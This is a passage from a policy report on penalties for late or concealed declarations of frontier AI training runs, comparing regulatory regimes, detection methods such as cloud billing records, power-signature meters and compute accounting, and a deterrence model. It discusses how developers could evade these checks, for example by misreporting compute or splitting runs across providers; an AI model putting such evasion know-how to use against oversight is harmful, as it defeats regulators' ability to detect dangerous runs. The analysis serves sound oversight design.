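| 1 month | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 months | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| 5 months | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 12 months | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The government can collect the ordinary penalty without proving intent, unless the taxpayer shows reasonable cause. To collect the higher penalty, it must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual civil test of "more likely than not". A tax official whose only evidence is a late return can therefore impose the ordinary penalty at once and seek the higher one later if the evidence supports it.

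The penalty for a careless understatement on a tax return is usually 20% of the underpaid tax, and the penalty for a fraudulent one is 75%. Someone committing fraud faces the same maximum rate for filing nothing as for filing a false return. In the FRONTIER Act example, by contrast, the owner who files a false report gains by filing it on time.

The penalty is also a percentage of the tax owed, so a late return normally carries no penalty if no tax is due. The NRC similarly considers what the missing report would have revealed. Basing the penalty on the tax owed also avoids the problem that arose in Philadelphia. The tax authority normally has three years from filing to demand more tax, but there is no time limit if the taxpayer filed a fraudulent return or none at all.

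### Energy data: five working days to comply

California requires energy companies to supply data to the state's energy commission. If a company fails to do so, the commission must notify it and give it five working days to comply. If the company still doesn't comply, the commission can impose a penalty, but only after a hearing. *Public Resources Code section 25321* (Public.Law) sets the penalty at $500 to $2,000 a day for each category of missing data.

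Suppose a company must file one category of data by day 0 and the commission notifies it on day 60. If the company supplies the data within five working days of the notice, it pays nothing, even for the first 60 days. If it waits until day 100, it owes between $50,000 and $200,000, because the penalty covers each day the violation "has existed", apparently including the first 60.

A wilfully false statement carries the same penalty of $500 to $2,000 a day, from the original due date until the company submits a correction, but this rule does not multiply the amount by the number of data categories. A company that honestly fails to supply three categories for 100 days could owe up to $600,000, while one that files a single false report covering all three might owe no more than $200,000. The section also leaves unclear whether a company that lied gets the five working days too. The company could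 argue that it does, because the rule on false statements sits under the same opening sentence as the rule on missing data.

The section applies to responsible corporate officers as well as companies, and a manager may care more about personal liability than about a few thousand dollars a day charged to the firm.

### The same late notice under each design

Suppose again that a complete and accurate notice for the 90-day example run arrives on day 60, 46 days late. The five designs would treat it very differently.

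| Borrowed from | Result for the notice that is 46 days late |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | Level III if the authority would have opened a substantial inquiry, or level IV and normally no fine if it would only have widened a routine check |
| Chemicals | The lowest of three size bands, since the run is 3.6 times the threshold. The lateness bands, which are in hours, would need redrawing |
| Personal data | Any amount up to 2% of turnover, or €200 million for a company with €10 billion |
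| Tax | 10% of an amount that AI law would have to define, or 30% for deliberate concealment |
| Energy data | Nothing if the developer files within five working days of an official notice. Otherwise $23,000 to $92,000 for each missing category |

Under the energy rule, the developer would pay no penalty if the authority first wrote to it on day 59, even if the developer's managers had held back a finished notice since day 10.

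### Which choices carry over to AI?

Giving notice before a penalty works in California because the energy commission knows which companies owe it data, so it can write to a company the day after a missed deadline. An AI authority often won't know that an undeclared run exists. A developer could keep the authority out of most of a training run by waiting until somebody asked, then file within five days and pay nothing. This kind of right to cure therefore suits incomplete declarations, where the authority already has a file open, and registration forms such as New York's disclosure statement, but not undeclared runs. S.5061 has a similar right to cure, but it concerns models already on sale, which the authority can find for itself.

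A short grace period after the deadline is safer if it ends when the authority asks about the run. A developer whose notice was sitting with an employee on holiday avoids a penalty, while one that is hiding a run gains little. The authority also loses little, since a week's grace would let the notice for the example run arrive on day 21 without a penalty, with 69 days of training left instead of 76.

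AI reporting rules could also use time bands, but the EPA sets its bands in hours because emergency crews have to reach a chemical leak quickly. For a model, the penalty could rise when training ends and again at release, because a notice is less useful to the authority after each of these points. On this scale, a notice on day 60 of the example run would fall in the lowest band and one on day 100 in the next. A 30-day band would be simpler to apply, but it would treat a run that ended after three weeks the same as one with months to go.

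A cap needs more care. The penalty for filing a tax return late stops growing after five months, but interest on the unpaid tax continues to build. An undeclared training run has no unpaid bill, so if the late-notice penalty reached its cap on day 75, the developer would then have no financial reason to file before release. The penalty should keep growing until a notice would no longer be useful, which is after release at the earliest. The percentage would also need a base other than unpaid tax. The cost of the computing could serve, since the developer has invoices for it, but it measures the size of the run rather than its danger.

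### Linking the penalty to an unknown hazard

The link between the penalty and the underlying hazard is the hardest feature for AI rules to copy. The NRC could establish how many patients in Philadelphia had received the wrong dose, and the EPA can usually work out how much of a chemical escaped. The hazard from an undeclared AI training run is harder to assess, because the model may be unfinished when the authority discovers the run, and even a finished model may have abilities that testers haven't found.

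An authority could use training compute as a substitute, as the EPA uses quantity. The authority would have the figure when it sets the penalty, and the figure gives a clear scale. The example run would be in the lowest band, and a run of 2×10^26 FLOP, 20 times the EU threshold, would be in the highest. But more compute does not always make a model more dangerous, whereas more of a toxic chemical is nearly always worse.

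Another option is to set part of the penalty immediately and the rest after the authority has evaluated the model. The European Commission has time to do this because it has five years to impose a fine. But a developer that realises on day 40 that it has missed the deadline would be asked to come forward without knowing whether the authority would multiply its fine after testing the model two years later.

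The NRC's question is probably the best one to borrow, with a small change. The authority would ask what it would have done with a punctual notice, given only the facts the notice had to contain. The answer depends on the authority's procedures, not on what the model later turns out to be. If the AI Office sent detailed questions to every developer that gave notice, every missing notice would have prevented an inquiry, and each would start at the same middle level of severity. If it normally only added the model to a list, a late notice would start at the lowest level. The authority could publish those procedures in advance so that a late developer could estimate its starting level.

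This approach also has a drawback, because two developers that each filed 46 days late would start at the same penalty level even if only one of their models was dangerous. That is acceptable only if the law has separate penalties for the dangerous model itself, as the EU's does for breaches of its safety duties. A law that only requires reporting, such as the order that President Trump revoked, would have no other penalty, so there would be more reason to make the late-notice penalty depend on the hazard.

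### Intent and time limits

All five regimes take account of intent, and a legislature could do the same for AI. The regimes differ in how much intent changes the penalty. When a violation is intentional, the NRC usually raises it by one severity level, which increases a reactor's base fine by 25% to 60% if the violation already carried one. American tax law triples the penalty rate. California's energy rule barely changes the amount, and can make an honest company pay more than a dishonest one.

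The tax model seems the most useful for AI because it matches each penalty to the evidence an authority is likely to have. The authority needs only the filing date to impose the basic charge, and it can apply the higher rate later if it proves concealment. But even the basic charge depends on a clear deadline. Before Twitter's regulator could say when the notice was due, it had to decide what the company should have known, and the EU's two-week limit has the same weakness. Setting the deadline at a fixed point, such as the start of training, would remove much of that dispute, although it would not help with runs that grow past the threshold later.

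A legislature could copy the tax rule on time limits almost word for word. If the time limit for punishing a safety violation starts when the violation occurs, a developer that keeps a run secret for long enough can escape punishment, as the Philadelphia hospital did for some of its errors. Starting the time limit when the developer files an accurate declaration would prevent this. It would also give a developer that had missed its deadline a financial reason to file that does not depend on the size of any fine.

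## How can an authority tell which kind of violation it is facing?

If an AI authority penalised lateness first and pursued concealment later, as American tax officials can, it would need to find out which late filers were hiding something and which models were dangerous. No AI law sets out a complete procedure for this. The steps below combine powers the European Commission already has with proposals from researchers, several of whom were writing about agreements between states.

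1. Fix the date on which the duty to declare arose.
2. Ask the developer to explain the delay and hand over its internal compute forecasts.
3. Compare the declared figure with records that the developer does not control.
4. Check the model's hazards at the same time, without waiting for the reporting case to finish.
5. Classify the reporting violation, and decide separately whether the developer broke a rule about the development itself.
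6. Close the case, impose a penalty or escalate.

The Commission can already take most of these steps under the AI Act. Step 3 is the weakest, because the Act gives the Commission good access to a developer's records and much less to anyone else's.

### When the duty arose

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, has published six studies by outside experts on applying the Act to general-purpose models. In one of them, Erben and colleagues examine when a developer can be expected to know that a run will cross the threshold. Three to twelve months before training, a developer planning its infrastructure knows little more than the most compute it could use. Two to six weeks before, it is running small experiments to settle the design. In the last days or weeks, it commits the chips and fixes the configuration. Erben and colleagues recommend that the duty to notify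 arise at this point, though their views are their own and do not bind the Commission.

The study is inconsistent about when the commitment occurs. Its table puts it between a few days and two weeks before training, but its summary recommends a first notice when the developer settles its compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before. For the 90-day example run, the two-week deadline would fall on day 11 if the commitment were made three days before the start, and on day −14 if it were made four weeks before. A notice filed on day 60 would then be 49 or 74 days late, respectively.

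Even so, the date a developer commits chips is a good one to use, because the commitment often leaves a record outside the company, such as a signed and dated cloud contract. An engineer's estimate may exist only in a spreadsheet. The date works less well for a developer that owns its chips, and it may not work at all if developers move to continuous training, in which a model keeps learning with no distinct start. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest using the date a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time.

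They would also require two later filings, one when training ends and one when the model is final. Article 52 requires only the initial notice. With the later filings, an authority could compare each developer's forecast with its final figure and soon learn which developers regularly underestimated.

### The explanation and the forecasts

The Commission can ask for both with an Article 91 request for information. According to Mondaq, the Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, so the request also records what the Commission was asking about and when. That record could settle a later dispute over whether a developer came forward before the Commission had found the violation.

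Some of the evidence should already exist. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to keep technical documentation of their training compute, training time and energy consumption. Erben and colleagues point out that this rule also applies below the systemic-risk threshold, so a provider that says its model stayed under 10^25 FLOP should have a figure on file. If it has none, it may have broken the documentation rule, whatever the true total was.

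Forecasts matter most for training runs that grew. Erben and colleagues propose that developers supply their planned minimum and maximum training times with the notice, along with details of the cluster and its expected utilisation. A stated range of 20 to 90 days would show that the developer had foreseen a later extension. The authority should ask for the original files and their edit history, since anyone can write a modest forecast afterwards.

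A developer may also refuse to answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear inspection regimes can presume a substantive violation when a state does not cooperate. The AI Act has no such presumption. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing, but it would still have to prove that the provider was hiding a run.

### What independent records can show

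| Record | What it can show | Main limit | Can the Commission get it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs and documentation | Compute used, dates, changes of plan | The developer controls them | Yes, by an Article 91 request |
| Cloud bills and customer records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | They show time rented, not exactly what ran | From the developer. Its power over cloud companies is unclear |
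| Chip inventories | Who could carry out a large run | Capacity does not prove use | Only in part, from public reports |
| Power measurements | Whether a site's electricity use looks like training | Somebody must install the meter beforehand | Energy totals only |
| Partial re-running of declared work | Whether the declared training really produced the model | It cannot reveal work that nobody declared | Untested |
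| Whistleblowers | Intent, and runs that left no other trace | Someone must know and be willing to speak | Yes |

The easiest check compares two estimates of the same run, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Gaps between twofold and tenfold are ambiguous. For instance, a developer could bring the example run below the threshold by reporting 9×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the true figure. A fourfold gap would justify asking for the numbers behind each estimate, but it would not prove fraud. The check would not detect a developer that falsified both estimates consistently.

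Cloud companies are a better source because they have their own reasons to keep accurate records. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into a total number of operations. By day 60, the example developer would have paid for about 13.5 million hours on its 9,400 H100 chips. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 4.8×10^25 FLOP in that time. If the developer claimed that its model was still below 10^25, it would have to explain why the chips had averaged less than 21% of their peak speed, or what else they had been used for.

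Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing and basic technical data could probably show how much compute a customer used and whether it was for something like large-scale training. Finding out more, such as what data a developer used or whether it ran a particular safety evaluation, would require access to the customer's code and data. Cloud records can therefore help prove that a notice was due or that a run broke a compute cap, but they cannot show whether the developer did its safety tests.

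The records also have gaps. Some leading developers own their data centres or work closely with the companies that do, which makes the records less independent. A developer can also split a run between several cloud companies, so that no single company has records of all of it. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, who also doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission clear authority to demand the records. They suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company for records and submit them as proof. An honest late filer would have good reason to do so.

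Inventories help the authority decide whom to ask. Erben and colleagues propose a register of large computing clusters, built from public announcements, disclosure duties and perhaps records of chip sales. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Countries could begin these inspections immediately, but inspectors would need physical access to the sites.

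Power use is a newer source of evidence. When thousands of chips train one model together, they switch between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's electricity use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. It identified at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute observation. A day has 288 such observations, so a site with no training run would produce about three false alarms daily if the authority acted on each observation alone.

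Combining a full day's readings works better. In the simulation, this caught at least 87% of runs under the strongest disguise tested, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. But the readings came from a simulated data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. Meter readings also don't reveal which model is being trained or who the customer is.

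The authority will usually have to get evidence of intent from people. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets staff and contractors report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The office's two complaint channels are less useful here because one excludes the duties of model providers and the other, for companies that build on someone else's model, covers only Articles 53 to 55, not the duty to notify in Article 52.

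Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations. An undeclared run in a known data centre would involve researchers, managers and the staff who oversee the cluster. A secret data centre would also involve builders, chip and electricity suppliers, and people in finance, procurement and law. Baker and colleagues warn that rewarding people who report violations could encourage false accusations, and suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report.

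### Compute accounting

The checks above look for signs of a particular run. In compute accounting, a developer instead declares everything its chips did, an outside party verifies the declarations, and the two then check whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a forbidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this method to prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. The method is a research proposal, and no AI law requires it.

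In one version set out by Baker and colleagues, the chip-hours that a declared job accounts for are

declared operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

An H100 at half its peak speed performs about 1.8×10^18 FLOP an hour, so the example run uses about 20 million chip-hours, and a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 5.6 million. A developer with 9,400 chips also has about 20 million chip-hours over 90 days, and it can rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by accounting for a little over 72% of them. A developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million and would have to account for more than 97%. The largest companies, which are the most likely to train dangerous models, therefore have to account for the largest share of their chip-hours.

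An honest developer with slow software can also appear to be hiding a run. Suppose its chips reach only 35% of their peak speed, so the declared run takes 28.9 million chip-hours. An authority that assumes 50% will calculate that the run needed only 20.2 million. The unexplained 8.7 million would be enough for a secret run of 1.5×10^25 FLOP. Assuming a lower utilisation would avoid the false alarm, but would also let an efficient developer use the surplus chip-hours for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest using a figure that developers can achieve in practice and helping the slow ones to reach it.

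Two alternatives rely on physical measurements. One estimates the number of operations from the chips' power draw, which also depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the cooling. The other checks whether power draw or data traffic matches the pattern each declared job should produce.

Accounting also requires proof that the declared jobs took place. A verifier could re-run parts of a declared training run and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart say this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's code and data, which they call a tall order. They judge the overall task difficult, especially against a determined state, and expect most of the technical methods to need years of research. A regulator dealing with a company under its own laws has an easier job because it can demand documents and fine the company for withholding them.

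### Checking the model in the meantime

The authority should begin the hazard check as soon as it learns of the run, because reporting cases are slow. Ireland's regulator took almost two years to decide a case about a two-day delay in Twitter's reporting. An AI model could be released and become out of date in that time.

One advantage of a late notice is that a partly trained model already exists and can be tested. Erben and colleagues point out that notices filed before training are of limited use for assessing risk, because there is no trained model yet. By day 60 of the example run, training is two-thirds complete, and the authority could ask to test a saved copy. The results would give only a minimum for the finished model's abilities, since it may gain more in the last 30 days.

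Whether the Commission may do this during training depends on whether the Act covers models still in testing, which is unsettled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission's guidelines also support a broad reading of the Act. Under them, a model's life starts with its main pre-training run, and providers of models with systemic risk are expected to assess that risk throughout the model's life.

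### How much one red flag proves

Suppose 100 developers have filed late and five of them are concealing dangerous runs. The authority uses a check that flags 80% of those five and 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing a dangerous run | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not concealing one | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 flagged developers, or about 30%, are concealing anything. That is six times the rate among all late filers and easily justifies an inspection, but a sanction based on the flag alone would be indefensible because about 70% of the developers punished would be innocent of concealment. About 1% of the developers that the check clears are concealing a run, so the authority can close most of those cases and accept that it may miss one.

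Reducing false alarms would improve the check more than catching the last concealer would. If the check flagged all five concealers and still flagged 10% of the other developers, the share of flagged developers who were concealers would rise only to 34%. If it still caught four concealers but flagged 1% of the other developers, the share would be 81%.

A second check also helps if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If the authority inspected the flagged developers with an independent method that had the same error rates, 3.2 concealers and about one innocent developer would remain flagged, so 77% of those flagged would be concealers. Two checks based on the same training logs would not achieve this, because one altered log could make both wrong.

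These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers. In step 6, the authority's response should match the strength of its evidence. Baker and colleagues describe responses to ambiguous findings that range from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive inspection, to a pause in extreme cases. They also mention partial penalties, to deter anyone from building up a serious violation through many doubtful ones. Article 101 requires an infringement, so the Commission could not fine a provider for a 30% chance of concealment, but it could fine the provider for the late notice, which it can prove, and keep investigating.

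### The day-60 notice, assessed twice

Suppose the developer of the 90-day example run files an accurate notice on day 60, before anyone has asked. The filing looks the same in both of the following cases.

| Step | Honest change of plan | The developer always knew |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty arose | Day 18, when managers extended a 20-day run. The notice was due by day 32 and is 28 days late | Day 0, when the developer finished its estimate of 3.6×10^25 FLOP. The notice was due by day 14 and is 46 days late |
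| Explanation and forecasts | Forecasts before day 18 show 8×10^24 FLOP and no longer scenario. The engineers did not tell the employee who files notices | Every forecast shows a 90-day run. The developer says it overlooked the deadline |
| Independent records | The cloud contract covers 20 days, with an extension signed on day 18 | The cloud contract covers 90 days from the start |
| Hazards | The authority tests the day-60 copy of the model | The same test |
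| Classification | Late declaration, probably negligent | Late declaration, at least negligent and possibly concealment |
| Outcome | A penalty for lateness or a warning, and the reporting case closes | A penalty for lateness, and an investigation into who saw the forecasts |

The forecasts in the second version do not prove concealment on their own, so the authority would next look for a draft notice that somebody held back or a message telling staff to wait. If it found neither, it would have to treat the developer as careless.

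The safety duties could complicate the result. In the Commission's view, they began on day 25 in both versions, so by day 60 the developer should have been assessing systemic risk for 35 days. The honest developer may well have no assessment, because nobody there realised that the duties applied, and it would then have committed a substantive violation too. The other developer may have a complete assessment that starts on day 25. That would show that it met its safety duties, but also that it knew the model was covered, which makes the missing notice much harder to excuse. An authority that assumed concealment and unsafe development always went together would misjudge both developers.

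### Acting before fault is clear

The argument for early protective measures is that a fine cannot undo harm. A model is equally dangerous whether its developer misread a deadline or lied, so the authority needs to know about the hazard before it acts but can determine blame later. On day 60, it still has 30 days of training left in which to act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fully reflect this reasoning, while EU interim measures reflect it only partly.

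The first argument for limits is that mistakes are expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, which Baker and colleagues assume for an H100 in one of their estimates, the example developer's idle chips would cost about $450,000 a day, or $13.5 million over 30 days. If the authority paused every flagged developer in the hypothetical group for that long, the 9.5 innocent ones would lose about $129 million in total, or $32 million for each dangerous run paused. Delays to their products would probably add to the loss. The policy could still be worthwhile if pausing a dangerous run had a better than 3% chance of preventing a billion-dollar disaster, but nobody can yet estimate that chance with any confidence.

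Companies may fear such orders more than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement. He said that having to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a one-time penalty.

Trade secrets are another reason to limit inspections, because training logs, code and model weights are among a developer's most valuable property and each inspection creates another chance for them to leak. The EU's implementing regulation has rules on confidential information, which the Future of Life Institute summarises in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Baker and colleagues suggest tests that report only whether a developer complied, and inspectors who read device logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. They would allow more intrusive methods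 only when the simpler ones leave real doubt.

Acting quickly can also deny a developer a fair chance to reply. The Commission's draft rules would have given providers at least 14 days to answer its preliminary findings, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the final version gives them at least 21. Cloud companies could act much faster, because they can suspend a customer's access at any time, as Egan and Heim note. But a private company should not have to decide on its own whether a rival or a major customer is hiding something. Baker and colleagues propose that several parties approve any enforcement action of this kind.

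The authority can often avoid stopping the training run, which is the most expensive measure. It could instead forbid release until it has tested the model, which would cost the example developer almost nothing before day 90 because the model is not finished. Forbidding release would not help if the danger came from the training itself, the developer's internal use of the model or theft of the weights. For those risks, the authority could require tighter security or restrict internal use, and stop the run only if its tests showed that lesser measures would not be enough.

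## How large should each penalty be?

A developer that has missed its deadline can file late or not report at all, and the size of the penalties affects which it chooses. Economists have studied the same choice since the 1960s, mostly in work on crime and pollution. That work includes no data on AI developers, so the dollar figures in the model below are assumptions. They illustrate how the penalties interact, and no authority should copy them as they stand.

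### Expected penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offender as someone who weighs benefits against costs like anyone else. Such a person responds to the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction, which amounts to an expected penalty of $100.

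An authority can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by fining them more. Larger fines are much cheaper, because catching people takes inspectors, investigators and judges, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker shows that if offenders cared only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy would combine a very low chance of punishment with a very large fine. A 20% chance of a $50 million fine and a 1% chance of a $1 billion fine both give an expected penalty of $10 million, but the 1% chance requires far fewer inspectors.

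This would be a poor plan for AI developers. Many could not pay $1 billion, and most laws cap fines well below that. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment deters more than its severity, and he cites estimates for seven serious crimes, such as robbery and burglary, that usually support this view. Estimates for crimes like these are weak evidence about companies with legal departments. Stigler's objection to very heavy penalties applies more directly to companies.

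### Marginal deterrence

Someone choosing between a small wrong and a large one considers the difference between the two penalties. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. The harsh punishment may deter some people from stealing at all, but it gives those who steal anyway no reason to take less. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for discouraging people from committing a larger wrong instead of a smaller one. Stigler concludes that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence", meaning that the larger wrong must carry a larger penalty.

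A developer that is already late to report a training run can go on to hide it, and can skip its safety tests because nobody is watching. Suppose the fine for hiding a run is $50 million and the law caps a developer's total fine at that amount. A developer that has decided to hide a run then risks no further fine by skipping the tests. The penalties therefore need to rise at least twice, first from lateness to concealment and then again if the hidden development also broke a safety rule.

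Stigler adds that punishing innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the gap between the punishment the guilty can expect and the punishment the innocent can expect. An authority that treats honest late filers as concealers encourages concealment for the same reason.

### Why those who come forward should pay less

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended this reasoning to people who report themselves. With Stigler's $1,000 fine and one in ten chance of conviction, an offender pays $100 on average. If the authority lets anyone who confesses pay slightly less than $100, a wrongdoer who cares only about the average will confess. The offence costs almost the same as before, so deterrence hardly changes. But the authority no longer has to find the people who confessed, and it can keep the same one in ten chance for everyone else with fewer investigations.

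Self-reporting also replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a study of American environmental enforcement, credit Kaplow and Shavell with showing that self-reporting can lower the costs of both risk-bearing and enforcement. They also point out that Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes offenders know about all their violations without having to look for them. An AI developer's engineers usually know how much compute a run has used, but the people responsible for filing reports may not.

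The discount for self-reporting should not remove the whole penalty, because then nobody would have a financial reason to obey the rule. The Kaplow and Shavell result depends on charging self-reporters roughly what they would have paid on average if they had stayed silent.

### A late developer's choice

A small model applies this to AI. A developer past its deadline files if

late penalty so far < (chance of detection × concealment penalty) − value of hiding.

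The value of hiding is what the developer gains by keeping the authority away, such as releasing earlier or avoiding the cost of answering questions. The chance of detection must be the chance that the authority both finds the run and proves concealment. In the model, the concealment penalty replaces the late penalty, so a developer pays one or the other. The chance of detection and the value of hiding are also held constant, although in practice both would change as release approached.

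Suppose the authority has a 20% chance of detecting a hidden run, the concealment penalty is $50 million and hiding the run is worth $4 million to the developer. Staying silent then costs the developer an average of $6 million (20% of $50 million, minus $4 million), so filing late is cheaper as long as the late penalty is below $6 million. The late penalty reaches that amount after 600 days at $10,000 a day, 60 days at $100,000 a day or 6 days at $1 million a day.

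In the 90-day example run, notice was due by day 14, so a developer that discovers its mistake on day 60 is 46 days late. It would owe $460,000 at the lowest daily rate and $4.6 million at the middle one, and would do better to file in both cases. At $1 million a day, it would owe $46 million, and staying silent would save it $40 million on average. At that rate, a developer has less than a week after the deadline to correct an honest mistake before silence becomes cheaper.

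The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Late penalty at which silence becomes cheaper | Days at $10,000 | Days at $100,000 | Days at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6 million | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| Detection chance of 10% | $1 million | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Detection chance of 40% | $16 million | 1,600 | 160 | 16 |
| Concealment penalty of $25 million | $1 million | 100 | 10 | 1 |
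| Concealment penalty of $1 million | Silence always pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concealment penalty added to the late penalty | $7.5 million | 750 | 75 | 7.5 |

If the penalty for concealment is $1 million, a developer that stays silent pays an average of $200,000 in fines and gains $4 million. It would stay silent even if the authority charged nothing for late reporting, so adjusting the daily rate would not help. The maximum penalty is $1 million under California's SB 53 and for a first violation under New York's higher tier, although neither state requires developers to declare training runs.

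The last row covers a law under which a developer that the authority catches pays both penalties. Each day of delay then also makes discovery more expensive, which gives the developer a little longer before silence wins. (The row assumes that discovery would come soon after the decision. If it came later, the late penalty would have grown further.)

If late and concealed runs carry the same penalty, it can never persuade a late developer to file. With a $50 million penalty, filing late costs $50 million for certain, while staying silent costs $6 million on average, so the developer saves $44 million by staying silent. Doubling the penalty raises that saving to $88 million. A single penalty does give developers a strong reason to file on time, which may be enough for one that knows its deadline, but it gives no reason to file to a developer that realises on day 40 that its notice was due on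 day 14.

The same problem appears if developers don't trust the authority to distinguish late filers from concealers. Suppose a developer owes $1 million for lateness but thinks there is a 10% chance of being classified as a concealer. Filing then costs, on average, 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $50 million = $5.9 million, just below the $6 million cost of silence. If the chance is 11%, silence is cheaper. A law with two well-chosen penalty tiers can therefore fail if officials are vague about which one they will apply.

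The right concealment penalty also depends heavily on how much a developer could gain by hiding. Pausing the example run for 30 days would leave about $13.5 million worth of chip time idle, at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. A developer that was sure a late notice would lead to such a pause would have at least that much to gain by hiding. The concealment penalty would then have to exceed $67.5 million to make filing the better financial choice, even with no charge for lateness. This fits Stigler's rule that expected penalties should rise with expected gains. The authority also has a reason not to pause late filers automatically, since the prospect of a pause makes hiding more attractive.

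### Developers with a safety violation to hide

The calculation so far applies to a lawful run. Suppose the developer has also skipped safety tests, that the penalty for this is $30 million, and that the authority will learn about it from the notice. Filing then costs $30 million plus the late penalty. Staying silent costs $12 million on average, which is a 20% chance of paying $80 million, minus the $4 million gained. Filing would therefore cost more than silence even if the late penalty were zero.

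The authority could offer to cut the safety penalty too, but it would have to bring the total below $12 million, a reduction of more than 60%. Developers that file on time would then have reason to complain, since they would pay the full $30 million for the same safety failure. A legislature might accept that to learn about dangerous models the authority would otherwise miss. If it won't, it should expect leniency to bring in mainly developers whose only mistake was the late notice, and rely on detection for the others.

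### Caps, discounts and better detection

A cap could keep the late penalty below the level at which not filing becomes cheaper than filing late. In the starting case, a cap of $5 million would always leave filing at least $1 million cheaper. At $100,000 a day, though, the penalty would reach that cap after 50 days and then, like the capped tax penalty, give no further reason to hurry.

The risk of discovery would still put some pressure on a late developer. If the 20% chance is spread over 100 days, each day without a report carries about a 0.22% chance of a $50 million penalty, or an expected penalty of roughly $110,000. But developers may not perceive a risk that small, and there is no risk if nobody at the authority is looking. A lower daily rate may therefore work better than a cap. If the example developer plans to release its model on day 120, its deadline passes 106 days before release.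 At $50,000 a day, it would owe $5.3 million by then, so the penalty would grow throughout the period when a notice is most useful and still stay below $6 million.

A discount for self-reports has a similar effect. If the authority halved the late penalty for developers that filed before it asked, the limit at $100,000 a day would move from 60 days to 120. The authority could still charge the full rate to developers that waited to be asked. But the discount has to be predictable to influence developers. Article 101 of the AI Act does not guarantee a discount, so a developer deciding whether to come forward can only guess what it would receive.

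No discount will persuade every developer to report, because developers differ in how likely they are to be found out. Feess and Walzl's *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* models offenders who learn their own chance of being caught only after the offence and then decide whether to confess. An AI developer might learn on day 50 that a former employee has been talking to journalists. Suppose the chance of detection is spread evenly among developers from 0% to 40%. With the other figures unchanged and a late penalty of $2 million, the 70% of developers whose chance is above 12% will file. Waiving the late penalty entirely raises that share only to 80%. The remaining 20% think they are so unlikely to be caught that only a larger concealment penalty or better detection would persuade them to file.

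Feess and Walzl find that the best discount gets smaller as offenders differ more, if their chances are evenly spread in this way. For other distributions, they find that some effects raise the best discount and others lower it. The theory supports offering some discount, but an AI authority would know too little about the distribution to calculate the percentage.

Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 40% increases the expected fine as much as doubling the concealment penalty to $100 million, and it works even where a law limits the fine. Suppose the law caps a small developer's fine at $15 million, much as Article 101 does in euros. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $3 million, which is less than hiding is worth. At 40% it is $6 million, and filing is less expensive than hiding if the late penalty is below $2 million. Better detection is harder to achieve than a higher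 fine, though, because cloud records, power meters and whistleblower channels require additional money and legal powers.

Penalties can also discourage a developer from checking its own compliance. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe this problem for polluters, whose internal audits create documents that a regulator can demand and employees can leak. A developer might avoid calculating its training compute because a file showing 3.6×10^25 FLOP would prove that it knew how much it had used. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose reducing the fine to the extent that the company's own investigation helped the authority find the violation, whether or not the company came forward. An AI authority could do this for developers whose compute logs helped it discover that a notice was late, and charge the full fine to those that kept no logs.

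### When a fine becomes a price

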